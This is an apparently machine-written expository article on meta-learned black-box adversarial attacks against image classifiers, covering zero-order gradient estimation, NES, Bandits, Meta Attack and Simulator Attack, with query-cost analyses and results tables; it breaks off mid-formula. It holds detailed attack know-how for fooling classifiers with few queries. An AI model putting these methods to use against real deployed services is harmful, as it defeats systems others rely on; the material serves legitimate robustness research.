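# Meta-learned attackers and simulator models for black-box attacks on image classifiers

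## Black-box attacks, query costs and learning to learn

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, truck or frog. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute such an alteration quickly. A black-box attacker can only send in pictures and read the scores that come back, and may need thousands of tries to find one alteration that works.

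Since 2019, several research groups have tried to reduce the number of queries needed for a black-box attack by training the attacker beforehand on classifiers and images it already has. Their training methods come from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to build models that learn a new task from very little data.

### The attacker's problem

The classifier under attack is the target model, and a query is one image sent to it together with the scores it returns. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, define black-box access as the ability to supply any input and read the predicted probability of every class, without being able to compute a gradient. Score-based attacks use the returned scores, which may be probabilities or logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Mahmood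 and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of twenty black-box attacks, distinguish score-based attacks from decision-based attacks, which use only the top label, and from transfer attacks, which build the adversarial image on a different model in the hope that it works on the target. Assuming that the attacker can read every score is fairly generous. Google Cloud Vision, for instance, returned scores for only some of the top classes when Ilyas and colleagues attacked it.

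Every attack works within a perturbation budget, a cap on the size of the change, because an attacker without one could swap the picture for another. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common L-infinity budget for it is 0.031, or about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. If all the pixel values moved by that much, the L2 norm of the change would be about 1.7.

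An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label and a targeted attack seeks a chosen wrong label, which is harder. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole problem as a minimisation with two constraints. For an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$,

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \text{queries} \le Q,$$

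where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $p$ names the norm, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success. The success rate is the share of attacked images that end up misclassified as intended within both limits. Papers commonly average the query count over successful attacks only, so an attack that gives up on the hard images can look cheap. A query count needs its success rate beside it.

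Most of these attacks use some form of the margin loss for $\ell$. It goes back to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who listed seven candidate functions that reach zero or less exactly when the attack succeeds; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses the name "margin loss" for the one that compares logits. Write $z_j(x')$ for the logit of class $j$, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the attacker's chosen class. Then

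$$\ell_{\text{untargeted}} = \max\Big(0,\ z_y(x') - \max_{j\ne y} z_j(x')\Big), \qquad \ell_{\text{targeted}} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\ne t} z_j(x') - z_t(x')\Big).$$

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5.0 for cat, 3.2 for dog and less for everything else. The untargeted loss is the difference between the top two, 1.8. If an alteration changes the logits to 3.9 for cat and 4.1 for dog, cat minus dog is negative, so the loss is zero and the attack ends. Logarithms of the probabilities give the same loss as logits, because the normalising term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for every class and cancels in the subtraction. Du and colleagues use log probabilities.

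### Where the queries go

With the weights in hand, the standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget. Under an L-infinity budget the step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_k))\big),$$

with step size $\eta$ and with $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the pull-back. A black-box attacker can run the same loop if it can estimate the gradient $\nabla\ell$ from loss values alone. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation.

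The plainest estimate nudges one coordinate at a time. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A Taylor expansion of $\ell(x+he_i)$ and $\ell(x-he_i)$ shows that their constant and second-order terms agree, so subtraction removes them and leaves

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x+he_i)-\ell(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

with an error that shrinks as $h^2$. In practice $h$ cannot be too small, because rounding and noise then swamp the difference.

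Estimating a gradient takes two queries per coordinate. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient needs 6,144 queries. A 64×64 Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 coordinates and needs 24,576. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that one gradient for Inception-v3, a network that takes 299×299 images, needs 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. In 2018, one commercial image-recognition service charged $2.40 or more per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a single gradient step on a 299×299 image costs about $1,280. Chen and colleagues avoided estimating the full gradient by updating small batches of coordinates and searching in a lower-dimensional space.

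Natural evolution strategies, or NES, replace the coordinates with random directions. Ilyas and colleagues brought the method to this problem. Rather than the loss at $x$, consider its average over a small Gaussian cloud around $x$, that is, the expected value of $\ell(x+\sigma u)$ where $u$ has independent standard normal entries and $\sigma$ sets the width of the cloud. The gradient of an average over a distribution equals the average of the loss times the gradient of the log-density. For a Gaussian centred on $x$, the gradient of the log-density at the point $x+\sigma u$ is $u/\sigma$. So

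$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\,\ell(x+\sigma u) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\ell(x+\sigma u)\,u\big).$$

The right-hand side contains only loss values, and the attacker can approximate it by sampling. Using each direction together with its opposite reduces the variance and gives the working formula

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(x+\sigma u_i)-\ell(x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i .$$

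Each bracketed difference is roughly $2\sigma$ times the slope of the loss along $u_i$, so the estimate adds up random directions, each weighted by the slope along it.

The estimate now takes $2n$ queries, with $n$ chosen by the attacker, but it is less accurate. For a gradient in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$. On a 32×32 color image, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.13, and reaching 0.5 takes about 2,050.

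An attack can succeed even with an estimate this rough. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip. Coin flips are right half the time, so about 60% of the signs were correct in all. After one step of size 0.05, more than 60% of the images were misclassified. With NES estimates, a full targeted attack on Inception-v3 succeeded on 99.2% of images and used a median of 11,550 queries, about 1/46 of the number that Chen and colleagues counted for one coordinate-by-coordinate gradient.

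*Prior Convictions* also argues that to do much better than NES, an attacker needs to know something about the gradient beforehand. NES nearly coincides with least-squares estimation, which is the best available method without such knowledge. Ilyas and colleagues pointed to two regularities: gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values. They built both into an attack called Bandits. On Inception-v3, with an L-infinity budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the failure rate of untargeted attacks fell from 22.2% with NES to 4.6% with Bandits, and the average number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,735 to 1,117. The case for learned attacks is that a trained network might find more regularities than these two, which people identified by inspecting gradients and coded by hand.

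### Borrowing from a surrogate model

Another classifier is an obvious source of prior knowledge. A surrogate model is one whose weights the attacker holds and uses in place of the target, and perturbations computed on it often fool other networks too. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, review the proposed explanations: different networks share many of the directions along which small changes raise the loss, and their decision boundaries, the surfaces where one predicted label gives way to another, tend to align. Because the alignment is only partial, a perturbation that just crosses the surrogate's boundary may stop short of the target's. Agreement between the two networks matters more in a targeted attack, which has to move the image into the region of one particular label, and Ilyas and colleagues note that transfer often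 fails in this case. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, add that the efficiency of transfer drops drastically when the two models are dissimilar. An attacker who cannot see the target has no direct way to check how similar they are. One remedy is to train the surrogate on the target's outputs, but Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, object that this takes many queries and has to be repeated for each new target.

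### Learning to learn

Ordinary training fits a model to one problem, while meta-learning uses many problems, called tasks, as training examples. Typically, each task is to recognise a new kind of object from a few photographs, and the trained model should then recognise unfamiliar kinds of object from equally few. A meta-learned black-box attacker adapts to a new task using a few queries instead of photographs.

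The two algorithms that matter here both learn a set of starting weights $\theta$, and both have two levels. The inner update adapts the shared weights to a single task. The outer update then changes the shared weights so that such adaptation works better next time. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method known as MAML. With $L_i$ for the loss on task $i$, one inner step is

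$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),$$

and the outer update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

The outer update computes the loss at the adapted weights, on fresh data from the task, but takes the gradient with respect to the starting weights. This gradient measures how a small change in the starting weights would change the loss after adaptation. Computing it requires differentiating through the inner update, "a gradient through a gradient", which involves second derivatives and takes more memory and computation. First-order MAML reduces the computation by ignoring the second derivatives, and Finn and colleagues found that it did nearly as well on a standard image benchmark.

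Reptile, from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, drops the differentiation altogether. It trains on each task for several ordinary steps, looks at where the weights ended up, and moves the shared weights part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\theta_i' - \theta).$$

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta = 1$, and two tasks, A and B, have losses $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Each task gets two inner steps with step size 0.5. The weight goes from 1 to 3 to 4 on task A, and from 1 to 0 to −0.5 on task B. The displacements, +3 and −1.5, average 0.75. With $\beta = 0.2$, Reptile sets the shared weight to 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.15.

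On the same numbers, MAML starts with the loss gradients at the adapted weights, −1 for task A and +0.5 for task B, which sum to −0.5. It multiplies this sum by the rate at which the adapted weight changes with the starting weight. Each inner step halves that rate, so after two steps it is 0.25. The outer gradient is therefore −0.125, and the new weight is 1.025. First-order MAML leaves out the factor of 0.25 and gives a new weight of 1.1. In a real network, the factor is a large matrix that depends on the weights, and MAML's extra computation comes from accounting for it.

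Reptile resembles plain training on all the tasks pooled together, and with a single inner step the two are identical, as Nichol and colleagues point out. One inner step changes the weights by $-\alpha$ times the task's gradient, so the average change is $-\alpha$ times the average gradient. With two or more inner steps, the update gains an extra term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task agree, so that learning from one batch helps on the next.

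Their example of the benefit is a set of sine waves with random height and phase. The average target over all tasks is zero everywhere, so pooled training only teaches the network to output a flat line. A Reptile-trained network also starts with a roughly flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it traces the whole curve. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that Reptile saves time and memory, but has a weaker theoretical basis because it does not directly optimise for fast learning, and may do somewhat worse than MAML in some settings.

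### What an attacker can learn in advance

Research on black-box attacks has applied these ideas in four ways. An attacker can learn to predict gradients, which replaces most of the finite-difference estimates. It can learn to imitate the target's outputs, so that a local network answers queries in the target's place. It can learn perturbations, either as a single good starting point or through a generator that produces a candidate for each image. Or it can learn a search rule that chooses the next random change based on the results of previous ones.

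The word "task" means something different in nearly every case.

| Method | Learned in advance | What counts as a task | Classifiers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack, by Du and colleagues | Loss gradient for an image | One classifier, with its set of images and gradients | Three, for a CIFAR-10 target |
| Simulator Attack, by Ma and colleagues | Logits for a query | The queries of one attack, on one image and one network | A pool of networks, one drawn at random per task |
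| Meta Conditional Generator, by Yin and colleagues | Distribution of perturbations for an image | The attack on one image | One |
| Meta Square Attack, by Yatsura and colleagues | Size and colour of the next random square | No separate inner task; training averages over attacks | One |

Meta Attack uses Reptile and treats each classifier as one task. The tasks share the same images and differ only in their gradients. Simulator Attack follows MAML, and its tasks are recordings of Bandits attacks. The inner update uses the early queries in each recording, and the outer update uses the later ones. This mirrors the real attack, in which the network adapts to the target's first outputs and then predicts the rest. The Meta Conditional Generator also uses Reptile, with sixteen images per batch and four inner steps for each.

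Meta Square Attack does not update its controllers' weights during an attack. The controllers adapt because they receive the recent success rate as an input. Yatsura and colleagues write their objective as an average over classifiers and images, but they train on 1,000 images and a single ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. They say in a footnote that more classifiers could improve generalisation but that one was enough.

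A fifth method mixes the two arrangements. Fu, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, learn one starting perturbation for a given target label. They adapt it on a mini-batch of images, test the adapted version on another batch and update the original. This is first-order MAML applied to a perturbation instead of a network's weights. The method uses four surrogates but averages their gradients at every step, so the separate tasks are batches of images rather than classifiers.

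"Meta-learned" can mean trained across many classifiers, which prepares an attacker for new classifiers, or trained across many images on one classifier, which prepares it for new images. Yin and colleagues call what carries over between networks model-level transferability and what carries over between images example-level transferability. Their generator learns example-level transferability through meta-training. For model-level transferability, it relies on the ordinary similarity between surrogate and target, plus whatever it can correct using the target's responses to queries. Simulator Attack trains on different classifiers and learns to adapt to each. Meta Attack does so in principle, but three classifiers are a small sample of the networks it might face. Its published pseudocode also shows a single inner step, though the text allows several, and with a single step Reptile is ordinary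 training on the pooled gradients.

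## Predicting the target's gradient from the image

Estimating the gradient by finite differences takes two queries per coordinate at every step. Meta Attack replaces most of these estimates with the output of a neural network, which Du and colleagues call the meta attacker. The network takes an image and returns a predicted loss gradient, one number per coordinate. Every few steps, the attacker measures the target's actual slope along some coordinates and uses these measurements to correct the network.

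### Training the meta attacker

Training takes place before any contact with the target. It needs a meta-training set, meaning classifiers and images that the attacker already has. To attack a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues used three other convolutional networks (VGG13, VGG16 and GoogLeNet) and 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For Tiny ImageNet they trained on VGG13, VGG16 and ResNet-18 and attacked VGG19 and ResNet-34, which are deeper relatives of the training networks. The procedure is short:

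1. Run every image through every classifier, compute the untargeted margin loss, and backpropagate it to the pixels. Each classifier now has its own set of image-gradient pairs, and each set is one task.
2. Give the meta attacker $A_\theta$ random starting weights $\theta$.
3. For each task $i$, draw a small batch of images $X$ with their gradients $G_i$, and take one or more gradient steps on the squared error $\|A_\theta(X)-G_i\|_2^2$. This gives the adapted weights $\theta_i'$.
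4. Move $\theta$ part of the way towards the average of the $\theta_i'$, which is the Reptile update, and go back to step 3.

The meta attacker has the architecture of an autoencoder. Four convolutional layers reduce the image to an eighth of its width and height, and four deconvolutional layers expand it again. The network learns to output a gradient map the same size as the image, rather than to reproduce the image as an ordinary autoencoder does.

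The network's only input is the image. Nothing tells it which classifier it is facing, so before fine-tuning it predicts the same gradient for every target. The best it can do at that point is a compromise. For a single image, the prediction $a$ with the smallest total squared error over $n$ classifiers is the average of their gradients:

$$\arg\min_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|a-g_i\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

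How useful the average is against a new classifier depends on how far classifiers agree. Suppose that every gradient has length 1 and that any two classifiers' gradients have cosine similarity $c$. The average over $n$ classifiers then has cosine similarity

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

with the gradient of a classifier outside the training set. If $c$ is 0.1, three training classifiers give 0.16. More classifiers help, but the value never passes $\sqrt{c}$, here 0.32. To get beyond that ceiling, the attacker needs information from the target, and in Meta Attack it can enter the network only through changes to the weights.

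The argument for using Reptile is that taking several inner steps per task favours starting weights that need only a little fine-tuning to predict a particular classifier's gradient. With only one inner step, training fits the average across classifiers.

### Attacking a new classifier

Two settings govern the attack. The number of coordinates it works on at a time is $q$, and the number of iterations from one correction to the next is $m$. Du and colleagues set $q$ to 500 for colour images, with $m$ at 5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Tiny ImageNet. An attack on one image goes like this:

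1. In an ordinary iteration, feed the current image to the meta attacker and treat its output as the gradient. Keep the $q$ coordinates with the largest predicted gradient and ignore the others.
2. In every $m$-th iteration, take the $q$ coordinates chosen in the iteration before and estimate the slope along each by finite differences. Then fine-tune the meta attacker for a few steps, so that its predictions on those coordinates come closer to the estimates.
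3. Shift the $q$ coordinates by a small multiple of the gradient, predicted or estimated, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Send the new image to the target. Stop if the target misclassifies it, and otherwise start the next iteration.

Written out, with $I$ for the chosen coordinates and $\hat g$ for the finite-difference estimate, the fine-tuning loss is

$$\big\|\,[A_\theta(x)]_I - [\hat g]_I\,\big\|_2^2 .$$

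Fine-tuning uses only the measured coordinates, but every output of the network depends on the same weights, so correcting the prediction for one coordinate also changes the predictions for others. If the target turns out to be more sensitive than predicted along some edges in the image, fine-tuning may raise the predictions along other edges too. The attack relies on this generalisation because it never measures most of the coordinates. It also relies on the network to choose which coordinates to measure, so if the network wrongly rates a coordinate as unimportant, the attack doesn't query it individually.

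Du and colleagues assume that the target returns only its few highest probabilities. The top two are enough to compute the untargeted loss while the true class still ranks first. A targeted attack also needs the score of the chosen class.

### Counting the queries

With $q = 500$, one round of finite differences takes 2 × 500 = 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 the attack runs one round every five iterations, so it averages 200 queries per iteration, plus one to check each new image. Du and colleagues report an average of 1,583 queries for an untargeted attack, which is enough for about eight iterations. A full gradient for a single CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, roughly four times as many.

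Most of the queries come in periodic rounds, though. The first four steps on an image use predictions alone, so an attack that succeeds within them takes at most four queries. An attack that succeeds at the fifth iteration takes just over 1,000, and one that succeeds at the tenth takes just over 2,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a round comes every three iterations, or 333 queries per iteration on average. The reported averages of about 3,270 queries correspond to about ten iterations, whereas one full gradient takes 24,576 queries.

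Both savings have drawbacks. In tests on CIFAR-10 with $q$ between 350 and 600, a larger $q$ raised the success rate but also the distortion and the number of queries. A larger $m$ means fewer rounds of finite differences but leaves the network uncorrected for longer.

### Results on the original datasets

Du and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, including MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits. For MNIST they trained a separate meta attacker and set $q$ to 128. Two of the comparison methods also use finite differences. ZOO, by Chen and colleagues, takes them along single coordinates, while AutoZOOM, a later variant, takes them along random directions and searches a compressed, lower-dimensional space. Each cell below gives the success rate, the mean L2 distortion and the mean number of queries.

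| Attack | Target | Meta Attack | AutoZOOM | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | MNIST, small network | 100%, 1.77, 749 | 100%, 1.86, 2,412 | 100%, 1.61, 21,760 |
| Untargeted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94%, 0.34, 1,583 | 100%, 0.28, 3,112 | 100%, 0.30, 8,192 |
| Untargeted | Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 99%, 0.53, 3,278 | 100%, 0.54, 8,904 | 100%, 0.52, 27,827 |
| Untargeted | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 99%, 0.53, 3,268 | 100%, 0.45, 9,770 | 100%, 0.47, 25,344 |
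| Targeted | MNIST, small network | 100%, 2.66, 1,299 | 95%, 2.52, 6,174 | 100%, 2.63, 23,552 |
| Targeted | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93%, 0.77, 3,667 | 100%, 0.51, 9,082 | 100%, 0.55, 66,400 |
| Targeted | Tiny ImageNet, VGG19 | 54%, 1.24, 11,498 | 87%, 1.45, 53,778 | 74%, 1.26, 119,648 |
| Targeted | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 54%, 1.21, 12,897 | 95%, 1.15, 52,174 | 60%, 1.03, 88,966 |

Meta Attack uses the fewest queries in every row, between about a half and a fifth of AutoZOOM's count. In the untargeted attacks, its only notable loss is six percentage points of success on CIFAR-10. It also beats Bandits in all four untargeted comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, Bandits succeeds on 91% of images with an average of 4,491 queries. The MNIST counts are less certain, because the paper's appendix gives 1,103 and 1,971 queries for what appear to be the same two attacks.

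Meta Attack's targeted results are weaker. On CIFAR-10 its distortion is about 1.5 times AutoZOOM's, and on Tiny ImageNet it fails on 46% of the images. AutoZOOM fails on only 13% and 5% of them, but needs four to five times as many queries. An attacker who must change a particular image to a particular label might well prefer AutoZOOM.

One likely cause is that the meta attacker receives no information about the target class. Du and colleagues describe only an untargeted training loss, so the network learns which changes make a cat look less like a cat. Making a cat look like a deer takes different changes, which the network has to learn during fine-tuning. For each image, they targeted the next class on the list, a rule that a network trained on targeted gradients could have learned from the images alone. Image size may also matter, since the 500 coordinates are 16% of a CIFAR-10 image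 but only 4% of a Tiny ImageNet image.

### How accurate the predicted gradients are

Du and colleagues also compared the estimated gradients with the true ones for the Tiny ImageNet ResNet-34, which they could compute because they had the target's weights. In untargeted attacks, the average cosine similarity with the true gradient was 0.356 for Meta Attack and 0.395 for ZOO. Meta Attack took 3,268 queries, and ZOO took 25,344.

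ZOO is a weak baseline here. Finite differences over every coordinate would give a cosine close to 1, and ZOO presumably scores far lower because it works on a small batch of coordinates at a time. NES is a better comparison. By the formula $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$, with $d$ = 12,288 coordinates and two queries for each of the $n$ directions, NES needs about 3,570 queries to estimate a single gradient with a cosine of 0.356, which is more than Meta Attack uses on average for an entire untargeted attack. This is the paper's best evidence that a network can supply useful gradients with few queries.

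In targeted attacks, Meta Attack's cosine falls to 0.225, while ZOO's falls only to 0.363. ZOO measures the targeted loss directly, so the change of goal affects it little. One would expect Meta Attack's larger drop if its training had prepared it mainly for the untargeted loss.

However, the test does not separate the trained network's predictions before fine-tuning on the target from those it makes afterward. The figure of 0.356 therefore combines what the network learned beforehand with what it learned from fine-tuning on a thousand queries at a time. Even an untrained network, fine-tuned in the same way, succeeded on many of the test images.

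### Where the method struggles

The meta attacker is trained on unaltered images but has to predict gradients for images that an attack has already changed. Ma and colleagues, who developed the rival Simulator Attack, blame this mismatch for inaccurate predictions. Their explanation is plausible because an attack pushes the image towards a decision boundary, and the runner-up class can change on the way, which changes the gradient of the margin loss. Successive gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their direction can still change a lot over ten steps. Fine-tuning partly compensates because it uses the current, altered image.

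Ma and colleagues also doubt that such a small network can predict such a large output. A gradient map grows with the image, reaching 268,203 numbers at 299×299 pixels. The Simulator predicts logits, and there are only 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet, whatever the image size. Ma and colleagues say Meta Attack changes only the 128 coordinates with the largest values because its full map is unreliable. Du and colleagues use 128 for MNIST but a less restrictive 500 for colour images. Their experiments stop at 64×64 pixels, so they leave open whether Meta Attack works on full-sized photographs.

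Meta Attack's most damaging limitation is probably the number of queries each correction takes. Bandits needs two queries for each gradient update, so it can succeed on an easy image after a few dozen. With its published CIFAR-10 settings, Meta Attack jumps from four queries to more than a thousand. Ma and colleagues attribute its poor results in their comparison to its reliance on ZOO-style estimates, though they did not test the same network with an estimator that needs fewer queries.

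### Later gradient predictors

Zhai, Zou and colleagues (2023) made that substitution in *Towards High Transferability on Neural Network for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, META-NES-ADAM, keeps the Reptile-trained network and the periodic corrections but replaces the finite differences with NES. On CIFAR-10, each correction uses 200 random directions and so requires 400 queries. With one correction every four iterations, the attack averages 100 queries per iteration, half as many as Meta Attack. It also updates the whole image at once instead of selecting $q$ coordinates, and it smooths the steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares.

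Meta Attack fine-tunes the network on nearly exact slopes for 500 coordinates and none for the rest, while NES provides a very noisy value for every coordinate. With 200 directions and 3,072 coordinates, the NES estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.25 with the true gradient, and about 94% of its squared length is sampling error. The network can learn only a limited amount from a few steps of fine-tuning on such an estimate, and some of the noise reduction may come from the running averages in Adam.

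In the reported results, untargeted attacks using the network succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an average of 960 queries, while ADAM-NES, the same attack without the network, used 8,000. In targeted attacks, the network version succeeded on 97.4% of images with 2,244 queries, compared with 91.9% and 8,000 queries for ADAM-NES. On a second target, a WideResNet, the targeted success rates were almost equal, at 92.8% and 93.3%.

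The comparison overstates the network's contribution. ADAM-NES used exactly 8,000 queries for every target, the total for its full run of 20 iterations at 400 queries each, so it evidently kept going after the image had already fooled the target. META-NES-ADAM stops at the first wrong label, so some of the drop from 8,000 to 960 comes from stopping early, and the results do not show how much. The 960 queries with full success are also not simply an improvement on Meta Attack's 1,583 with 94%, because larger changes to an image make an attack easier. Zhai and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, and their adversarial images had an average L2 distortion of 1.2, more than three times Meta Attack's 0.34.

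Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Query Efficiency of Meta Attack with Dynamic Fine-tuning*, changed a different part of the method by making the fine-tuning dynamic. They built on Du and colleagues' code and again tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither follow-up applied gradient prediction to larger images.

NonLinear-BA, a 2021 attack that Mahmood and Rathbun include in their survey, uses a trained network less ambitiously. With access to only the target's top label, it estimates gradients through a learned projection, which may be an autoencoder or another kind of generative network. The network narrows the directions to try, but the queries still determine the gradient. If the network is poor, the attacker wastes queries on unhelpful directions but does not follow a wrong prediction.

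### Using a surrogate's own gradient

A more basic problem with gradient prediction is that the attacker already has the classifiers that supplied the training gradients, and can use backpropagation to compute their gradients on any image exactly, without querying the target. Before fine-tuning, the meta attacker can only approximate these gradients.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) introduced P-RGF in the same month that Du and colleagues released their paper. P-RGF estimates the target's gradient from random directions, much as NES does, but biases the directions towards a surrogate's gradient. The strength of the bias depends on how similar the two models' gradients appear. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) points out that the ideal strength depends on the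 target's true gradient, so the attacker has to estimate that strength during the attack.

Even a mediocre surrogate is valuable because its gradient can replace many random directions. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), which applies the idea to attacks that see only the top label, treats the best available estimate as the projection of the true gradient onto the space spanned by the attacker's directions. If the attacker can measure slopes accurately and the directions are orthogonal, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is the sum of the squared cosines for the individual directions. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction contributes $1/d$ on average. A surrogate gradient with cosine $\alpha$ contributes $\alpha^2$, as much as $\alpha^2 d$ random directions, but takes no more queries to measure than one of them.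 On a CIFAR-10 image, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 is worth about 123 random directions.

Meta Attack's network adapts to the target, whereas P-RGF's surrogate stays fixed. But a surrogate can adapt too. The attack in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) picks places to alter at random, favouring those where the surrogate's gradient is large. At each place it tries a small smoothed change in both directions and keeps any change that lowers the target's loss. The full version, LeBA, also uses the target's responses to update the surrogate during the attack, so that both its outputs and its gradients come closer to the target's. This serves the same purpose as Meta Attack's fine-tuning, but the network being updated is a real classifier, and the feedback comes from the attack's ordinary queries instead of a separate round of a thousand.

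Surrogates have also done better in practice. In tests by Ma and colleagues, P-RGF with a single surrogate needed far fewer queries than Meta Attack. Gradient prediction still has one advantage, which is that the meta attacker needs only an image and can produce a gradient map whatever classes the target recognises. A surrogate trained on other classes has no score for the target's true class, so the attacker cannot compute the margin loss on it.

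Much of the later work on learned attacks does not predict the target's gradient. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) discusses AdvFlow, CG-Attack, the Meta Conditional Generator and DifAttack as attacks that combine prior knowledge with queries. The first three learn to generate perturbations or distributions over them. DifAttack trains an autoencoder to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine how it looks, and then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial ones.

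## Imitating an unseen target's outputs after a few queries

Simulator Attack, by Ma and colleagues, replaces the target for most queries with the attacker's own network, the Simulator, which takes an image and returns predicted logits. An older attack, Bandits, runs much as usual but sends most of its queries to the Simulator instead of the target. The attacker sends the rest to the target and fine-tunes the Simulator on the scores it returns. Most score-based attacks use each score once, to estimate a gradient, and then discard it. Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *MetaSimulator*, an early draft of the paper, call this a waste of information about the target.

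### The Bandits attack

At each step, NES uses a batch of queries (50 in Ma and colleagues' tests) to estimate the gradient, moves the image, and then discards the estimate, although the next gradient will point in nearly the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues designed Bandits to carry the estimate over to the next step. The name comes from bandit optimisation, in which a player chooses an action in each round, learns only the loss from that action, and tries to keep the total loss low over many rounds. In Bandits, the action is a guess at the gradient's direction.

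Bandits stores a running estimate $g$, an array the size of the image that should point in the direction in which the loss falls. It starts at zero. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, an iteration under an L2 budget has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ with a length of about 1.
2. Tilt the running estimate towards $u$ and away from it, and scale both results to length 1: $q_1 = \frac{g+\tau u}{\|g+\tau u\|}$ and $q_2 = \frac{g-\tau u}{\|g-\tau u\|}$.
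3. Query the two images $x+\delta q_1$ and $x+\delta q_2$, compute the margin loss $\ell$ of each, and update the estimate:
$$g \leftarrow g + \eta_g\,\frac{\ell(x+\delta q_2)-\ell(x+\delta q_1)}{\tau\delta}\,u .$$
4. Move the image a distance $\eta$ along $g$ and pull it back inside the budget: $x \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(x+\eta\, g/\|g\|\big)$.

The estimate $g$ moves towards $u$ if tilting towards $u$ gives the lower loss, and away from $u$ otherwise. Ma and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3, $\delta$ to 0.01 and $\eta_g$ to 0.1. Suppose the losses are 1.796 for $q_1$ and 1.799 for $q_2$. The difference of 0.003, divided by $\tau\delta = 0.003$, is 1, so the update adds $0.1u$ to $g$.

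The scaling in step 2 matters. For small $\tau$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$q_1-q_2 \approx \frac{2\tau}{\|g\|}\,\big(u-(u\cdot\hat g)\,\hat g\big), \qquad \hat g = g/\|g\|,$$

so the pair measures the slope only along the part of $u$ at right angles to $g$. On average the update therefore adds whatever part of the downhill direction $g$ is still missing. When $g$ already points straight downhill, the average update is zero.

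A single pair of queries gives very little information about a gradient with 3,072 coordinates. Bandits works because the image changes only slightly at each step, so hundreds of small corrections can accumulate in the same array before the true gradient changes much.

Under an L-infinity budget, the entries of $g$ stay between −1 and 1, and the update multiplies odds instead of adding. Writing $\Delta$ for the fraction times $u$ in step 3, the rule amounts to

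$$g_i \leftarrow \tanh\!\big(\text{artanh}(g_i)+\eta_g\Delta_i\big),$$

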